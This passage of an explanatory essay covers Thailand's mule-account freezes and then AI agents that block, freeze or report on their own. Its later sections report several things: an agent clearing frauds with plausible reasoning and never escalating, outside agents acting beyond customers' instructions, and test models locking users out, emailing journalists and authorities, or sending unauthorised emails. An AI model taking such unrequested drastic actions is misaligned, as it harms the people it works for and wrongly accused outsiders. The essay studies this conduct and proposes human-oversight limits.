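It is also unclear whether automatic release began on time. Innocent people were still losing access to their accounts in 2026, according to Thai PBS World's *Thai consumers increasingly vulnerable to scams in AI era*. By then, the central bank was instructing banks to tell customers why their accounts had been suspended, whom to contact and which documents to send. It had promised similar measures in September 2025.

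### When shops stopped taking transfers

The freezes also harmed people whose accounts weren't frozen, and queues formed at cash machines. A chicken-rice restaurant in Nakhon Ratchasima suspended QR payments because the owner couldn't guarantee that incoming transfers were clean. A durian and seafood vendor in Khon Kaen couldn't do the same because 70% to 80% of her sales came by transfer.

*Frozen bank account fears hamper QR codes* (Mornkum and Wiriyapong, 2025) reports the president of the Restaurant Association as saying that none of its members had lost access to an account. He pointed out that larger restaurants often have several accounts and buy ingredients on credit, while a street vendor may have only one account and need each day's takings to buy the next day's stock.

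The fear was reasonable, although the chance of a wrongful freeze was small. Thailand's main instant-payment system, PromptPay, handles more than 76 million transactions a day. If each of the 10,000 weekly flags came from a single payment, about one payment in 53,000 was flagged. A busy vendor who takes 100 payments a day would reach 53,000 in about a year and a half. The risk to an honest vendor was lower than this suggests, because many of the flagged accounts belonged to mules. Still, even a small chance of losing all working capital for a week is a good reason to prefer cash when most customers carry some.

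In January 2026, the central bank confirmed that worry about the freezes had led people to withdraw unusual amounts of cash and more merchants to take payment in cash (Thairath, *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025*, 2026). Payment habits returned to normal by October 2025. While it lasted, the scare also hindered the crackdown, because banks can't trace cash from one seller to the next.

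### From one payment to every account

Later rules added duties towards customers as well as stronger powers over them. The central bank's fraud guidelines took effect on 17 December 2025. They require banks to rate each customer's risk of being a mule or a victim, look for unusual transactions, possibly with AI, and set clear timeframes for helping customers affected by fraud, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues Mandatory Guidelines Enhancing Digital Fraud Controls* (2025). The last duty fits someone who has lost money to fraud better than a seller whose money the bank is holding, so the bank may not have to set a deadline for helping the seller.

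Thairath's *Crackdown on Mule Accounts* (2026) reports that Thai authorities had 3.56 million accounts on file as mule accounts by May 2026. The authorities sort these accounts by "shade". Thai PBS World describes where owners must apply to have their accounts released.

| Shade | Basis | Accounts | Where to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Frozen, with a prosecution under way | 829,200 | Anti-Money Laundering Office |
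| Dark grey | Under police investigation | 750,800 | Cyber police |
| Light grey | Linked to a scam, but no formal complaint from the victim yet | 456,800 | Each bank connected with the loss, account by account |
| Brown | A bank noticed suspicious flows of money | about 1.5 million | The bank that noticed, at least for "dark brown" accounts |

The brown group is the largest, and an account can be placed in it even if there is no victim. Innocent owners have to find out which color group their account is in before they know whom to ask to unfreeze it.

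In August 2026 a government committee reviewed draft criteria that go further. Thairath's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds via AMLO* (2026) reports that every bank would suspend all accounts held by anyone the authorities identify as a mule owner, and refuse to open new ones for that person. Authorities could also freeze high-risk accounts before any victim reported a crime. Banks had been moving from restricting accounts to restricting people since 2024, when the Bank of Thailand and Thai Bankers' Association (2024) announced that they would share names through a central fraud registry. Khaosod English's *DE Minister Steps Up Crackdown on Online Scammers* (2026), relying on the ministry's account, reports that the draft would connect that registry to two other databases in real time.

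This makes sense against a real mule, who could otherwise switch to another bank. It is far more dangerous for someone like the doctor whose ID number a gang had used, because he would have no account at another bank to cover his living expenses. The September promise to hold only the suspect sum would then protect a recipient only until someone classified them as a mule owner.

The draft tells people suspended by mistake to call 1441 and prove their identity. That would help someone the bank had confused with a person of the same name, but not the noodle seller, whose identity was never in doubt. Criteria in force since March 2026 do let the centre remove a person from the list and unlock their accounts if an investigation clears them, according to Thairath's *Royal Gazette Announces New Guidelines for Cybercrime Suppression Center* (2026).

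A separate regulation on refunds to victims, in force since mid-August 2026, gives holders of frozen accounts 90 days to object with evidence that the money is unrelated to the crime. Either side can then go to court (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Thailand Establishes New Refund Process for Victims of Tech Crimes*, 2026). On a literal reading, the noodle seller would fail that test because her 60 baht did come from a crime, even though she can prove she earned it.

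### What the crackdown gained

Losses from transfers that scammers tricked people into making fell 79%, from a peak of 8.59 billion baht in the second quarter of 2024 to 1.81 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That comparison exaggerates the improvement because it starts from a peak. Police figures show a smaller drop over a shorter period, with reported losses from online crime 19% lower in December 2025 than a year before. Thailand also restricted SIM cards, raided scam networks and planned a default limit of 50,000 baht on daily transfers, so the improvement can't be attributed to freezes alone.

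Weekly losses have fallen by about 520 million baht from their peak. If the freezes account for a tenth of that fall, they would save 52 million baht a week. If a wrongful freeze does 20,000 baht of harm on average, those savings outweigh the harm as long as fewer than 2,600 of the 10,000 accounts flagged each week belong to innocent people. Holding only the suspect sum might cut the harm of each mistake to a quarter, so the same savings would offset four times as many mistakes. The number of mistakes is unknown, and the calculation leaves out the shops that stopped taking transfers.

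It also treats all flagged accounts alike. Freezing a mule account while it still contains stolen money saves that money for the victim. Taking 25,000 baht from an honest appliance shop saves nothing overall, since the shop loses what the victim regains. The main reason for freezing sellers' money at all is that some sellers, according to the cyber police, stage fake sales for a commission. A bank can often distinguish them from honest sellers by asking for a delivery record.

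## AI agents that block, freeze or report on their own initiative

Most of the software described so far produced a score or applied a rule, and people had decided in advance what would happen next. An AI agent can choose its own next step. Given a broad instruction and the right tools, it can look up transactions, write to a customer, lock an account or email a regulator.

AI agents can be involved in blocks, freezes or reports in three different settings. A bank can use an agent to investigate alerts. A customer can use one to manage money, and the bank's fraud software may wrongly flag its activity as fraud. A general-purpose agent in an office can find what looks like wrongdoing and act against the people it works for without being asked.

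### Agents that investigate alerts

Firms that use agents on alerts mostly describe them as assistants. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, 2026). At OnePay, an American financial technology firm, an agent gathers evidence and recommends an outcome, but a human analyst always makes the final decision. When the agent misapplied a policy, the firm almost always found that the policy was ambiguous.

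An AI agent at Australia's Commonwealth Bank looks for new fraud patterns and drafts detection rules, which the fraud team approves before use, according to CommBank (2026). Approving a rule does not mean reviewing each payment it stops. The bank processes more than 20 million payments a day, so an approved rule that wrongly stopped 1 in 10,000 would block more than 2,000 a day.

None of these firms describes an agent that freezes accounts on its own, but some banks are moving towards automatic decisions. In *From automation to intelligence*, written for the software vendor Verafin, Taylor (2026) argues that automatic decisions in lower-risk cases come to feel "no different than tuning a traditional monitoring system". That comparison is fair for dismissing an obvious false alarm, because the customer never notices, but poor for freezing an account.

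The law leaves room for agents to do more on their own. From July 2027, EU rules will require human intervention before a bank closes an account based on automated processing, but perhaps not before it freezes one. India will require a senior person's approval from the same month. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), makes the non-binding recommendation that human oversight should fit a system's risk and autonomy.

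A July 2026 test gives banks a reason for caution. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave an agent 60 simulated mobile-money transactions, half of them fraudulent. A conventional classifier had given them all middling fraud scores, between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent, which ran on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' connections, and similar past cases. It had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give its reasons.

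The agent judged 39 cases correctly. Treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud would have got 43 right without the extra evidence. The agent's decision differed from the classifier's in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, though its written reasons stayed coherent. In one case, money went to an account that had started empty and received transfers from nine senders. The agent called the classifier's score of 0.677 "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. It then cleared the transaction, which was fraudulent, because the closest legitimate example resembled it more than the closest fraudulent one did.

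Sixty cases are too few to establish that the agent is worse than the classifier. They disagreed on eight, and each time the agent cleared a transaction that the classifier had flagged, letting through six frauds and sparing two legitimate payments. If the two systems were equally likely to be right in each disagreement, a split at least this uneven would happen about 29% of the time. The result also depends on the equal mix of fraudulent and legitimate cases. In a similar set of 103,165 uncertain transactions from the same data, only 184 were fraudulent. If the agent behaved the same way there, it would spare about 6,900 legitimate transactions that the classifier would flag and let through about 37 more frauds. The estimate of 6,900 has a very weak basis because it rests on the two legitimate payments, but innocent customers might well prefer the agent's mistakes.

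The agent never asked for help by choosing "escalate", which is harder to excuse because every case was difficult. Sharma then tried a fixed rule that sent a case to a person when the agent contradicted a fairly confident score. The rule flagged only two decisions, both wrong, but Sharma wrote it after seeing the results, and 19 of the other 58 decisions were also wrong.

### Agents inside customers' accounts

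*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reports that major US banks have detected outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Usually the customer has given the agent a password, which most banks forbid. Some agents phoned call centres or appeared to take steps the customer had not requested. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed the activity. One executive said the bank struggled to tell agents apart and to know whether the customer had authorised them.

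Most of this comes from anonymous sources. Morgan Stanley, which the same sources said was blocking outside agents, told Mills that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The report is good evidence that banks are worried, but weaker evidence that agents often exceed their instructions.

Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and that JPMorgan Chase is shutting them out until its own protective tools are ready. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. The security risk may be real, but these banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move idle cash from an account paying almost nothing to one paying 3.3% to 5%. Paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells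 Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

Agents could cause wrongful freezes because fraud controls look for unusual human behaviour. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, acknowledges in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that the predictive models behind fraud detection were not built to catch agent behaviour. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that speakers at a banking conference made a similar point about identity checks.

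Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep €1,000 in her current account and move the rest into savings at another bank. At 3 a.m. on payday the agent logs in from a data centre, adds a new payee and sends €2,400 within seconds. A thief with a stolen password would do much the same. If this happens every month, the account also starts to look like a mule account, because money leaves almost as soon as it arrives.

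A small group of such customers could make a good detector much worse. In the earlier example with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 47% of flagged accounts were fraudulent. If 100,000 of the 10 million customers began using agents and the detector flagged a fifth of them, the number of innocent customers flagged would triple to about 30,000, and only about 23% of flagged accounts would be fraudulent.

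The bank might also lose its mildest safeguard, which is asking the customer to confirm. An agent that can read the customer's messages can answer the request itself, so the answer no longer shows that the customer approves. A bank that can't trust the answer may freeze the account instead.

A customer who then complains has to admit sharing a password in order to explain truthfully that an agent made the payment. If the agent sent money to the wrong place, a refund is also doubtful. US rules generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, at least until the customer tells the bank to stop. How this applies to software is unsettled, and Albu reports that officials think the law may need clarifying.

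Separate credentials for agents would solve part of the problem. *Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026), a vendor's paper about checks on merchants, distinguishes identity from authority. A bank may know who an employee is, for example, but not whether that employee may change the company's bank details. For an agent, the bank would record whose agent it is, what it may do and until when. The agent might be allowed to move up to €3,000 a month to one named savings account. If something looked wrong, the bank could suspend the agent's access and leave the customer's card working. But banks would first have to admit agents officially, and so far most have authorised or are considering only read-only access.

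### Models that act on their own suspicion

A general-purpose model has no legal duty to detect crime, but it may still act on apparent evidence of crime. Anthropic reported this in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes its tests of the model. Testers placed the model in scenarios where users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it command-line access and told it to take initiative or act boldly. It frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one scenario, where a drug company was falsifying clinical trial safety data, the model tried to alert the US Food and Drug Administration.

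The tests used invented wrongdoing and unusual instructions, so they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic said that earlier models had behaved similarly, though less readily. It also warned that an agent could act in error if it received incomplete or misleading information.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests models for behaviours including whistleblowing. One model plays the people and systems around the model under test, and another grades what happened. In pilot tests, some models tried to report conduct that the scenario made explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that the frequency of whistleblowing varied widely between model families. Prompts urging moral behaviour raised it substantially, while extra tools and a detailed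 workflow lowered it.

Anthropic's later system cards include results from automated audits of this kind, which also cover unrequested actions unrelated to suspected crime. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes overstepped when operating a computer, and in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to finish a task. The same limits on what an agent can send would stop both these emails and wrongful reports.

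The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 essentially rules out unauthorised whistleblowing by the model for now. Anthropic accepted that such whistleblowing could be justified in principle once other options had run out, but argued that the model's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports of this kind.

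### Applying the lessons of account freezes

The Wells Fargo order required the bank to hold a suspect deposit, rather than freeze the whole account, when a hold was enough. A company can limit an agent in the same way by restricting its tools, which is more reliable than telling the agent to be careful. For example, an agent that checks invoices could have a command to hold a single payment but no command to lock out the bookkeeper. The whistleblowing experiments suggest that giving models milder options also changes what they do.

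Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, advises banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. In October 2026 a global watchdog asked financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). One workable trigger is how easily someone can undo the action. A bank could start from limits like these:

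| Action | Can someone undo it? | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer to confirm | There is nothing to undo | The agent may act alone |
| Hold one payment | Yes, by releasing it | The agent may act alone, for a few hours |
| Suspend another agent's access | Yes, by restoring it | The agent may act alone, with notice to the customer |
| Freeze an account | Only partly, because missed bills remain | A person approves, except for a brief emergency block |
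| Close an account | Only if the bank reopens it | A person decides |
| Report someone to an outside body | No | A person decides |

Restraints should also lapse unless someone renews them, as Thailand's seven-day suspensions do. An agent's hold could be much shorter, such as eight hours, so that a payment held at 3 a.m. goes out at 11 a.m. unless an employee extends the hold. The timer has to run in the payment system, outside the agent's control, and the system must stop the agent from placing a new hold based on the same facts. A bank without weekend staff would need longer periods, because otherwise a thief could wait for the hold to expire.

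Customer notices are easy to automate. As soon as an agent acts, the system could send the customer a standard message explaining what has been restricted, until when, and how to reach a person. The investigating agent shouldn't write its own messages to the customer, because it may have read a suspicious activity report and could reveal it. A fixed template filled in from the customer's own transactions is safer. An employee locked out of a workplace system needs the same information and the name of someone who can restore access.

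The reviewer must be someone, or something, other than the agent. Sharma's agent wrote plausible reasons for wrong decisions, so a reviewer who starts with those reasons may accept them. It would be better to look at the transactions first. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes oversight advice shaped by how little people can review at scale. A second model can help choose which of 10,000 actions a person should check, but it is a poor final reviewer for a customer's appeal, particularly if it is another copy of the first model. Lessard and colleagues similarly point out that two data vendors that repeat the same error have not confirmed anything independently.

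A log makes it possible to find out what went wrong. Sharma stored every lookup, the evidence it returned and the agent's final reasons, which showed that the agent relied too heavily on similar past cases. Lessard and colleagues would also record the policy that applied, the relevant times and any exceptions. An agent's log should include its instructions and model version, since either can change its behaviour. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Even a perfect log preserves false inputs without correcting them.

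The last safeguard is a named party who pays for mistakes. Under the earlier threshold formula, a bank that bears €20 of the cost of a wrongful freeze will act on far weaker evidence than one that bears €520. When an agent makes a mistake, its developer, the firm that deploys it and the person who gave it instructions can each blame the others. Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this with years of disputes over who was responsible for scams on Zelle, the American instant-payment service.

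The firm that deploys the agent should probably pay first, because it chooses the agent's tools and limits. It could then recover money from the developer if the fault lay in the model. This works less well when a customer installs a consumer agent, since an ordinary person can't assess how the agent will behave. In that case, the company that sells the agent should bear more of the cost.

### Where the comparison fails

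All of these safeguards depend on the injured person having somewhere to complain. A British bank customer can go to an ombudsman whose decision binds the bank, but there is no equivalent for someone an office AI agent wrongly reports to the police. Data protection or defamation law may help in some countries, but the person first has to find out that an agent made the accusation and which company ran the agent.

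The affected person may also have no contract with anyone involved. Suppose a shop's accounting agent decides that a supplier's invoices are fraudulent and emails the supplier's other customers. The supplier never agreed to the agent's terms and can't use its appeal form. Banks sometimes harm outsiders too, such as the Thai vendors whose accounts were frozen during tracing, but those vendors at least had accounts at the banks that froze them.

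An accusation is also much harder to undo than a freeze. A bank can release frozen money the same day, though it can't undo a missed rent payment. If an AI agent emails an accusation to a journalist or regulator, the company can apologise but can't make the recipient forget it. Since the company can then only offer redress, the checks have to come before the agent acts.

False accusations become a bigger problem at scale. Suppose agents running on one model carry out 10 million office tasks, of which 100 involve serious wrongdoing. If the model reports 90 of these and wrongly reports 1 in 10,000 of the others, it makes about 1,000 false accusations, and only about 8% of its reports are right. No single company would see the pattern, because most would have no more than one false accusation.

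Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy misreads an unusual but lawful contract, a second copy may misread it too, whereas a second human investigator might catch the error. Someone who learns what triggers the model can plant false evidence that leads many companies' agents to act against a rival. A single correction can fix every copy, which is far quicker than retraining thousands of investigators, but somebody has to notice the flaw first. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems for banks*, warns that unexpected actions may be difficult to spot in real time and can compound while an agent keeps working.

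### When an agent should act first

There is still a good case for letting agents act before a person reviews the case. Brazilian money mules moved stolen funds on within two to four minutes, and few banks could have an investigator read a file that quickly. Deloitte, the consultancy, argues that keeping a person in the loop may be insufficient, or even counterproductive, for agents. Always requiring human approval would protect some innocent customers but allow thieves to steal from others.

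An agent should act without waiting for a person when p > H / (H + L), the same threshold used earlier to choose between a hold and a freeze. Here p is the probability that the suspicion is right, L is the loss from waiting, and H is the harm to an innocent person if the agent doesn't wait.

Suppose a person can review a payment within an hour. Holding it until then costs an innocent customer €5, and letting a fraudulent payment go loses €2,000. The agent should hold the payment if the probability of fraud is above about 0.25%. With a laundering pattern that took months to build up, waiting an hour for review probably loses nothing, so the agent should wait. If a false report to the police does €20,000 of harm and a day's delay costs €500, the agent would need to be about 98% sure that the crime is real before reporting it.

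Emergencies are harder to judge. If a drug trial is about to injure patients and managers ignore every warning, L is enormous, and even a small probability seems to justify contacting the authorities. Whistleblowers are sometimes right, and a flat ban on reporting by models will occasionally protect a guilty company. But if models reasoned this way, anyone could trigger a report by staging an alarming enough scene. Models have also reported harmless conduct, which shows that their estimates of both p and L can be badly wrong.

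A company can make the choice less stark by keeping someone on call who is independent of the managers involved and has the authority to stop the work or contact a regulator. An agent could alert that person within seconds, so L would cover only the minutes before they respond.
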